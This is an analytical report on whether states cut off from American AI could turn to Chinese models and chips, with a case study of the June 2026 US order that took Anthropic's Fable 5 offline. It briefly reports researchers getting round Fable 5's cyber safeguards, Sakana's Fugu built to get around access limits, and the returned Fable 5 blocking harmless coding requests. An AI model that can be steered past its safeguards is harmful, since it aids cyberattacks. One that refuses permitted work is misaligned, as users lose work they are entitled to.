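At Horinger's ratios, 61,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion and draw almost 130 megawatts before cooling, two-fifths of what the Tarapur nuclear station could generate. The state could manage with fewer chips if it delayed some jobs until night. DeepSeek's users also pay very low prices, and they would probably use a bigger model less. But the estimate ignores that long inputs slow down the model's writing, which would increase the number of chips needed.

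The state could also get by with fewer chips if it ran a smaller model, at some loss of ability. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The work per token is roughly proportional to that number, so GLM-5.2 would need about 40 per cent as many chips as Kimi K3, or some 23,000 in the busiest hour.

The estimate for agents depends most on the engineers, because without a cache, reading alone would take about 229,000 chips on average instead of 6,400. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips, and anyone may copy it. But Zhong Xinlong, a researcher interviewed by 科技日报, points out that DeepSeek has not released everything a full service needs, including some of the software that manages the cache across many machines. A state would have to write the missing parts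 or find people who could. According to Epoch AI, the choice of software can change a model's speed more than tenfold on identical chips.

### What the supplier can still stop

A supplier can cut off rented computing power at once, but it can't easily recall chips that a state has already installed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a US bill, the Chip Security Act, that would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. Such checks could expose smuggling, but a state that left its installed chips in place would pass them.

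The supplier can refuse to sell new chips or spare parts, carry out repairs or provide software updates, but these refusals take effect slowly. The state can keep running Kimi K3 with the software it already has, although a later model with a different design may need an update. Chips that break cannot be repaired or replaced, so if 5 per cent failed each year, a stock of 1,000 would shrink to about 860 in three years.

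Even a slow decline in the alternative's value can restore a lot of leverage. In the earlier example, where breakout was worth 50, an alternative worth a steady 8 a year left the state with a loss of only 18. If the alternative starts at 8 but loses a tenth of its value every year, the loss rises to about 52, just enough to deter the state. But much of that loss lies many years ahead, so it would matter little to a government that expected to have its own frontier model in three years, or to find another source of chips.

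A state attempting breakout also needs chips to train its frontier model, and a chip can't do that while it is processing requests from hospitals and ministries. The state may have ample chips for public services but far too few to do both.

### How much Huawei can make

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the most likely source of replacements. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for the year would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total.

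Memory is the main constraint. Leading AI chips rely on stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Huawei has used a stockpile of foreign memory and some smuggled supplies, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's Ascend chips this year use a slower type of memory, which makes them better suited to reading tokens than to writing them. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output by then.

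A cut-off state doesn't have to keep up with the United States, so Huawei is more useful to it than a comparison with Nvidia suggests. By the estimates above, serving a million chat users would take about 0.1 per cent of Huawei's 2026 chip output, and a million heavy users of agents about 7 per cent. Huawei could supply one state with a million heavy agent users without much trouble, but ten such states would need more than two-thirds of that output.

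Huawei's chips are also better at running models than their computing speed implies, because how fast a chip generates tokens depends heavily on how fast it can read data from memory. The version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory has about the same memory speed as the H100. Epoch AI assumes that this version costs $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300, and at that price the Ascend and the B300 offer equal memory speed per dollar. Nvidia's more mature software probably still gives its chips an advantage in practice.

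DeepSeek already relies on Ascend 950 chips to handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the model generated about 138 tokens a second for each request, which a customer would find fast. But DeepSeek designed this model to be cheap and quick, and the engineers who know it best were running it, so another team running Kimi K3 on the same chips should expect lower performance.

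The evidence on training is more mixed. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family, which includes GLM-5.2, on roughly 100,000 of Huawei's older Ascend chips and none from Nvidia. DeepSeek had also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A state with less experience than either company would probably find Huawei's chips more useful for replacing lost services than for building a frontier model.

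### Does China have any to spare?

Chinese AI companies are short of chips themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the shortage will worsen because demand is growing exponentially. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the computing capacity of even Huawei's showpiece, Horinger, at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still be far less than Colossus 2 has now.

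Sending a chip abroad also means giving up the substantial revenue it could earn at home. According to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026), DeepSeek's service earns 118 yuan, or nearly $18, per chip per hour at off-peak prices. A chip that worked continuously at that rate would earn $20,000 in about seven weeks. This leaves out the costs of electricity, buildings and staff, and few services are busy all the time, but a foreign government would evidently be bidding against companies with good reason to pay a lot.

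Huawei has begun to serve foreign customers anyway. In June 2026 it was still considering whether to deploy Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). By November a group of Chinese companies including Huawei had opened a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of Ascend 950 chips for foreign clients, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). On 30 November Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) reports notable demand, partly for geopolitical reasons.

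At Horinger's costs, $150 million buys the equivalent of about 1,900 H100s. By the earlier estimates, that could serve two million chat users but only about 31,000 heavy users of agents. The Horinger cluster is also in China, and customers only rent time on it, so a state that relied on it would be subject to whatever political terms China set.

American export policy affects how many chips China can spare for other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China could then build data centres in other countries as well as at home. Chatham House reported in April that the Trump administration had relaxed its controls on the H200 and put a 25 per cent tariff on it. Each H200 that reaches China makes it easier for a Chinese company to part with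 an Ascend chip, so Nvidia's sales to China can weaken American leverage over third countries.

A cut-off state could also buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an analysis of trade records that is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $40,000 each, before the smugglers' markup, 1,000 chips would cost $40 million, little more than 1 per cent of that amount. Export controls would have to be very tight to stop such a small purchase. Buying 61,000 chips would cost at least $2.4 billion and be much harder to hide.

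### Cheaper models, hungrier agents

These estimates will date quickly because the cost of running a model of a given ability is falling fast. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another.

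If the number of chips needed to serve a million chat users fell in line with the 13-fold estimate, it would drop from 930 to about 70 in a year. With a threefold fall, it would drop to about 300. Either way, the supplier would soon have little hold over a state that wanted only today's services.

A cut-off state would miss part of the saving, though. Prices fall partly because developers make smaller models that do the same work, which the state can download if somebody publishes them. But they also fall because chips improve, and the state may be unable to buy new ones. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A state with a fixed stock of chips would quickly fall behind other countries.

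Use is growing even faster than costs are falling in some places. Even if each token had become 13 times cheaper to produce, OpenRouter's 29-fold growth in the year to November 2026 would have required more than twice as much computing power as before. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things and customers also changed which models they used. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. No country could keep that up for long, but skilled users can apparently find a lot of work for agents once they are good enough. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

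Falling costs therefore weaken the leverage from withholding chips most for work of a fixed size, such as processing a country's tax forms. Cyber defence and research have no fixed size, since a team with ten times as many agents can search for more flaws or try more experiments. A state that wants AI for those purposes will keep needing new chips as long as its rivals can buy them.

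## Would Chinese suppliers be a lasting replacement, and on what terms?

China is the only country besides the United States that could supply a cut-off state with strong models, the chips to run them and engineers to set them up. Its companies already market all three abroad. But the Chinese government has considerable influence over how long such help would last, and in October 2026 it proposed rules that would give it more control over which AI technology leaves the country.

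### What China offers and who takes it

Chinese AI companies give away weights and charge for much of what a customer needs to use them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with how Huawei and ZTE, China's two big telecoms equipment makers, sold phone networks to poorer countries on cheap state credit. Alibaba's free model, Qwen, steers customers towards Alibaba's cloud service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot's income from its own paid API has reportedly tripled since the model's release.

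Huawei has launched a cloud region in Egypt, along with an Arabic language model. It has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Z.ai pitches "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects.

The training figures are pledges. Few governments seem to have committed to Chinese AI alone. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately combine American and Chinese base models, and African projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants.

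Chinese companies could stop releasing free models for commercial reasons, without any order from Beijing. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) points out that Chinese developers have too few chips to serve all their users while also training new models. Publishing the weights lets foreigners use a model on their own chips, and the attention helps the company find investors and staff. A company with plenty of chips might prefer to keep its best model closed and sell access to it.

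The Chinese state also uses the models for diplomacy. Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first time attending. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that he promised to support open-source models and to provide AI as an "international public good". China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same time. Many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals.

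### How Ethiopia got its second supplier

In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit to build a national phone network. Sharma writes that no Western lender would match the offer, which did not require Ethiopia to liberalise its economy. The government kept control of its telecoms, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

Ethiopia awarded very large contracts without competition and took on debts that would last more than a decade. By the time it wanted to expand the network, it had lost much of its bargaining power, so it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

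That helped because the two companies had to compete. But both were Chinese, so the second contract would have given little protection if the Chinese government had told both to stop. Sharma's account covers prices and contracts and gives no instance of Beijing using the network to dictate Ethiopian policy. A state choosing among Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would be in a similar position. It could probably get a good price, but one government could restrict all three.

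AI models are easier to replace than phone networks, at least for now. The United States has approved almost $5 billion to remove Chinese equipment from its rural networks, and the work is unfinished after six years. Moving a Chinese model onto American chips, by contrast, takes days. Sharma expects Chinese models to become harder to leave as countries train engineers on Chinese tools and adapt the models to local needs. DeepSeek has also designed a number format for its models to suit the next generation of Chinese chips, which may eventually tie its models to those chips.

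### Is Beijing going to restrict its best models?

In July 2026 the Chinese government appeared to be considering severe limits on foreign access to its AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The limits could cover both open and closed models, but they might apply only to future ones, and the government might never adopt them. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a version in which foreigners could no longer download the weights but could still use the models as a service.

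On 17 July Xi told the Shanghai conference that the world should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers thought this settled the question, but Webster disagreed, because the second of the speech's four points was about "security and controllability" and the speech ended with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. Chinese policy documents have long treated development and security as equally important without saying what happens when they conflict. In August, Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

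Webster also thought the government was unlikely to change its mind out of fear that dissidents would use open models against the Communist Party, since the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to China itself was a more plausible reason. The government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 but did not, so it presumably considered the risk from that model acceptable.

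On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the thresholds for large models, which come from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Under these thresholds, the controls would apply to a model that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the controls would apply to it if Moonshot were releasing it for the first time.

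The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches the customer, as a ministry spokesperson explained to Xinhua, the state news agency:

| How the foreign customer gets the model | Treatment under the October draft | Could the Chinese side end it later? |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls | Yes, at once |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | Yes, the company runs the servers |
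| Customer's own servers | Licence required | Not easily |
| New open-weight release | Near-automatic licence | No |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls | No |

Apart from open releases, the draft places the lightest restrictions on the forms of supply that are easiest to withdraw. A government that had just lost an American API could therefore sign up for a Chinese one with little trouble, but it would need Beijing's permission to install a restricted, closed model on its own machines.

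The draft would ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, and of any large model trained on what China classes as "core data". It would also restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. These restrictions would matter a great deal to a government, and they cover uses close to those for which open models were already the weakest substitute.

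The draft is much milder on open weights than the July version, which would have stopped downloads. Companies had warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, and this may have helped soften the draft. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies. By the following week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had reportedly registered and gained the right to publish models and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

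Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Chinese open models will probably keep coming in the near future. But even an automatic licence requires an application, and once the system exists, officials could start refusing some applications without a new law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised businesses in the summer to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would arrive abroad immediately with downloadable weights, and that is still the sensible precaution.

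### What an uncertain supplier is worth

A state deciding whether to break an agreement has to guess whether China will help, so it should discount the value of Chinese services for that uncertainty. In the running example, the American benefit is worth 10 a year and breakout is worth 50. Suppose Chinese services would be worth 8 a year. If the state were sure of getting them, it would lose only 18 through revocation, less than the 50 it would gain from breakout, and the threat would fail. If it thought the chance was one in two, the services would be worth 4 a year on average, the expected loss would be 54, and the threat would work. The threat stops working once the chance of Chinese help exceeds about 56 per cent.

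China might also begin to help and later stop, so even a fairly reliable replacement can be worth much less than a permanent one. If China is certain to supply the first year but has a 10 per cent chance of stopping for good each year after that, the expected loss is about 52. This is the same as for the earlier alternative that lost a tenth of its value each year. Such a supplier would last ten years on average, close to the eleven years that France supplied Tarapur.

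A downloaded model makes the gamble safer. Suppose the state has one worth 3 a year, which it can use if China refuses to help. The threat now works only if the chance of Chinese help is below 29 per cent, even though the model alone would be far too weak to defeat the threat.

The Chinese supplier will also want something in return, such as money, diplomatic support or contracts for other Chinese companies. It may also want the state to join WAICO, since the ministry's spokesperson has said that members will get easier terms for some technology exports. Suppose that supplying the state costs China nothing, and that the two sides bargain as equals. With no other source of AI, the state would keep half of the 8, which is 4, and would lose 54 from revocation. If it could use the free model during the talks, it would keep the 3 it already had and half of the remaining 5, which makes 5.5. It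 would then lose only 40.5 from revocation, and it would break out. The free model weakens the American threat here by getting the state a better deal from China, even though the state would end up using the Chinese service.

Competition among Chinese companies would lower the price further, as it did in Ethiopia, unless Beijing negotiated for all of them. These calculations also assume that a government is indifferent between a certain 4 and a gamble on 0 or 8. A government whose hospitals would stop working if it got 0 would probably want better odds.

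A state can keep using weights it has already downloaded even if Chinese policy changes, but they will become outdated. If developers everywhere stopped releasing the weights of better models, Kimi K3.1 Pro would do the same work in December 2027 as it does now, but its lag behind the best closed models would have grown from three months to at least fifteen. Sharma argues that countries depend more on the next release than on the model they have, which is truer of cyber defence than of routine office work.

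### When would China refuse to supply a violator?

China would have the clearest reason to refuse to supply a violator if it belonged to the agreement itself, because supplying one would put the limits on American development at risk. Its October draft would only help it keep that promise to a limited extent, since the draft does not cover API access. Beijing would have to order companies to cut off the violator by some other means. It could surely do so, since Webster has no doubt that it can stop companies from releasing weights, through law or otherwise. But the agreement would need to name hosted services explicitly, or China could follow its export rules and still give the violator most of what it had lost.

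Without an agreement, China might refuse because it feared the new programme. The ministry's spokesperson said that China wanted to work with other countries against the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that write and alter malicious code, partly to keep them from non-state groups. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. These developments make joint action easier to imagine than it was during the summer, but they don't commit China to punishing a third country.

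India's nuclear test in 1974 persuaded Washington and Moscow to cooperate on export rules in the middle of the Cold War, and a sudden AI breakout by a third country could have a similar effect on Washington and Beijing. But China kept supplying North Korea after the North had built nuclear weapons, because a collapse next door seemed worse. China's response would depend heavily on who the violator was, since it would have more to fear from a frontier programme in a hostile neighbour than in a distant country that bought Chinese equipment and voted with it at the United Nations.

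China could also refuse only part of what the violator wanted. It might withhold training chips and expert engineers, which Chinese companies badly need themselves, but keep selling chatbots, translation and office software. This would slow the breakout but do little to strengthen the threat of revocation, because China would still be replacing many of the services the violator had lost.

American pressure on the customer is another obstacle. Malaysia's reversal shows that a government that wants a Chinese system may still turn it down to avoid trouble with Washington. But Malaysia had a good relationship with the United States to protect. A state that had already lost its American AI would give way only if the United States could still threaten to withdraw something else, as it could with South Korea's military protection in 1975.

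### Would other suppliers be enough?

A cut-off state may not need Chinese suppliers. Mistral, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, have both published the weights of some of their language models. Either company's models could probably handle a good deal of routine government work. But in one week of November, the nine most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese or American. Popularity there is a poor measure of quality, but OpenRouter's customers could switch models easily, and few seem to have found a French or Canadian one worth switching to.

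France and Canada are also American allies, and both helped Washington stop South Korea's reprocessing plant, so their governments might well join a cut-off. Their companies might still sell, since businesses in allied countries often kept trading with states that the United States had sanctioned. An AI company would find such trade harder than a gold dealer would if it needed American chips to serve the new customer.

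American open models are a stronger candidate for a lasting replacement than Chinese ones. If every Chinese open model vanished, a state could still download Amazon's Ergo, which would leave the state about six months behind the best closed models instead of three.

*Model Panic*, a paper from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that older models can do more than their scores suggest. It reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, ran several free models in parallel on software in which Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos had found serious flaws, and got comparable results. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used a similar method to build Fugu, a system meant to get around limits on access to the best models, and reported that it matched Mythos.

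This is good evidence that a state could recover some lost abilities through clever engineering, though probably fewer than it suggests. The security firms searched code they already knew contained flaws, and finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack, as Kimi K3's results on Chrome suggest. Running many models at once also takes more chips, which a cut-off state may not have.

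R Street also thinks that if Beijing restricts its open models, American ones could become the only option that neither government controls. This is true of weights that are already public, which even a state that the United States is trying to punish can download. It is less certain for future models, because their developers are subject to American law. A state that broke an agreement with Washington would depend on Washington to let American companies keep publishing models that softened the punishment.

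## What did the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models show?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its two newest models to all foreign nationals, and the company shut both down worldwide until 1 July. The shutdown is the nearest thing to a field test of revocation, because people all over the world lost a frontier model overnight and had to find a replacement. It was not revocation in the strict sense, since no state had broken an AI agreement.

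### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' report led to the order. Anthropic says that much weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do everything described in the report, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

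The department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were already off when *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the news shortly after midnight. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that the US National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, also lost access.

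On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls.

A government can evidently have a closed model switched off within hours, but it may find it hard to cut off only the people it wants to exclude. An agreement between states would need to exclude a country, which is easier than excluding a nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, but both accuse Chinese developers of using those models to train competing ones, so blocking a country does not keep everyone out.

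The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated online access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions since 2009, it had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power it now claimed. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. A state threatened with revocation might reasonably ask whether American courts would uphold it, unless Congress had already settled the question.

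### What users could turn to

The order left every other Claude model running, including Claude Opus 4.8, and it did not affect OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Most users could therefore switch to a fairly close substitute without changing supplier.

Several open-weight models also came out that week, and The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists three as possible substitutes. Cohere's North Mini Code, released on 9 June, can run on a single H100 chip but scored only 27.6 on the same index. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code on the day of the order, and Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to some customers the day after. None of the three companies had built its model in response to the order. The common coding agents could work with any of these models, so a programming team could switch by changing the address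 its software sent requests to.

Accounts of GLM-5.2's release give different dates because Z.ai released it in stages. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives 13 June for subscribers to Z.ai's coding service and 16 June for the weights. NVIDIA and SemiAnalysis also date the weights to 16 June. For the first three days, GLM-5.2 was therefore available only as a hosted service, which Z.ai could switch off.

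Z.ai timed the launch as a reply to Washington. Its founder, Jie Tang, announced the model with a message regretting the sudden restriction of frontier models, and set the opening for 5:21, the time of day when the order had reached Anthropic. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted that the announcement came without benchmark results or a technical description, and that the company's web page for the model did not load. Z.ai may have brought the launch forward by a few days to take advantage of the news, but it could not have trained the model in a day and would presumably have released it that month anyway.

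### How close was GLM-5.2 to Fable 5?

Both companies published flattering claims about their models, so results from outside testers are a better guide. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports most of the scores below:

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (nine sets of economically useful tasks) | 60 | 56 | 51 |
| Code Arena WebDev (people vote on web pages) | 1,654 | below 1,593 | 1,593 |
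| AA-Briefcase (spreadsheets, presentations and memos) | 1,587 | 1,356 | 1,266 |
| PostTrainBench (improving language models by further training) | 30.7% | 34.1% | 34.3% |

Code Arena and AA-Briefcase use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a 61-point gap means voters would prefer Fable 5's web page to GLM-5.2's about 59 per cent of the time. With the 321-point gap on business documents, Fable 5 would win about 86 per cent of the time. A web designer could therefore have switched to GLM-5.2 with little loss of quality, but a consulting firm would have noticed the difference.

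GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Fable 5 on PostTrainBench, the test closest to the work of building AI. That might encourage a state planning breakout, but the test evidently doesn't track general ability closely, because Fable 5 also did worse on it than Opus 4.8, a less capable model overall. Organisations that had lost Mythos 5 were in a worse position, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

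These scores also indicate how much harsher a full revocation would have been. The best model still on sale during the shutdown scored 4 points below Fable 5. If the United States had withdrawn every American closed model from a state, the gap between Fable 5 and the best open model would have been 9 points.

The open models soon made up that difference. By 18 August, according to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had both scored 60, the same as Fable 5 in June. If the index stayed comparable over the summer, a user who had lost Fable 5 for good could have switched to an open model of the same overall standard after about two months. But a state under a lasting cut-off would also have missed American companies' new releases in the meantime, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in late July.

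### Did people switch?

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that uses daily figures from the marketplace OpenRouter, concludes that GLM-5.2 took customers from Anthropic. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of 9 June to 17.6 per cent in the week of 23 June, while Z.ai's share rose from a little over 1 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

The fall looks less dramatic beside the rest of the market. China's MiniMax lost 4.3 percentage points in the same two weeks, though it faced no export order. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 per cent but remained about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. This pattern would be expected if most people who had tried Fable 5 went back to older Claude models.

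The daily figures also make it doubtful that the order sent many users to Z.ai. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the shutdown, Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens on OpenRouter, fewer than its usual 63 billion. Z.ai's traffic jumped to 262 billion the next day and 600 billion the day after, as GLM-5.2 became widely available. The shutdown may have made people more curious about the new model, but a strong free model can attract users without a shutdown. Chen and Soni, writing for Reuters, cite a RAND study in which Chinese models' share of global use rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, when no American model had been withdrawn.

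Customers had been moving to cheaper models for months. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on a service connecting companies' software to AI models rose from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order, according to Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). In mid-July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) listed the same four companies in the top five, along with Z.ai.

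Spending data from American companies show even less sign that customers left in large numbers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 per cent. Only 5.8 per cent of businesses that spent money on AI used the platforms that offer open and Chinese models, and 93 per cent of those also paid Anthropic. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Its revenue in July was equivalent to $65 billion a year, compared with $47 billion in May.

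Most customers did not need the model they had lost. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in the month after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending with the company. The main reason was its price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had also returned with stricter safeguards that blocked harmless coding requests more often, so its low use after July somewhat understates what people had lost in June.

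None of these figures isolates foreign users, whom the order was meant to exclude. Ramp covers American companies, while the OpenRouter and Vercel figures combine customers from around the world.

### Why the shutdown was a mild test

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was cut off. In that time, Vercel's customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. That is fast uptake for a new model, but no hospital or ministry could have come to depend on it so soon. A state that had run its tax office on American AI for five years would have had far more to lose and more software to change.

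Customers also had good reason to wait. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and promised to work on restoring the models. A former manager at Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, told Chen and Soni that a company usually needs several months to move its AI systems. Many firms could not have finished moving before Fable 5 returned, even if they had started on the first day. Some European and American customers, especially in regulated industries, may refuse Chinese models however good they are. One analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some jobs to GLM-5.2 and keep American models for the rest. The cut-off lasted nineteen days, which was enough time to see programmers try a new model but not to see how a government would rebuild its public services.

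The shutdown also put few users at a disadvantage to their rivals, because it affected almost everyone alike. British and Japanese companies lost Fable 5, as did their American competitors. The exception was Mythos 5, which some American organisations got back on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for partners abroad. This unequal access was the part of the episode most like a real revocation, but it was brief, and there are no published figures on how the foreign partners coped.

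Above all, the order could not show whether the fear of losing access makes states keep their promises, because no foreign government had provoked it or could end it. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Trump administration over military contracts. If they were right, allied countries lost access to a frontier model because of a dispute between an American company and the US government.

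The episode is therefore better evidence about how reliable American supply is than about how effective an American threat would be. In the earlier example, even a small yearly chance of an arbitrary cut-off was enough to make the threat fail. One incident is not enough to work out the true chance, but after June a cautious government would find it hard to assume that the chance is zero.

### The longer drive for independence

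European politicians reacted much more strongly than one might expect from the usage figures. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) collected demands for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computing power and data under a country's own control. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

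The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called for public bodies to favour European suppliers and for Europe to train its own frontier models. It also warned that moving American services into data centres in France would not prevent another cut-off. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reported that the shutdown also revived the debate in India about relying on foreign technology.

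Some governments responded by seeking closer ties with an American company. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, urged the EU to persuade Anthropic to establish itself in Europe, without specifying whether he meant a subsidiary or something looser. A second American supplier would help if Washington had a quarrel with only one company, but not if it wanted to cut off the whole country. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at Washington's request, so even OpenAI's customers could not count on getting its newest model.

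Much of the drive for independence predates the order. The European Commission published its technology sovereignty plans on 3 June, nine days before the order. It aimed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and called for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but had not yet confirmed where the money would come from. Under the plans, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. South Korea had also already begun a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models.

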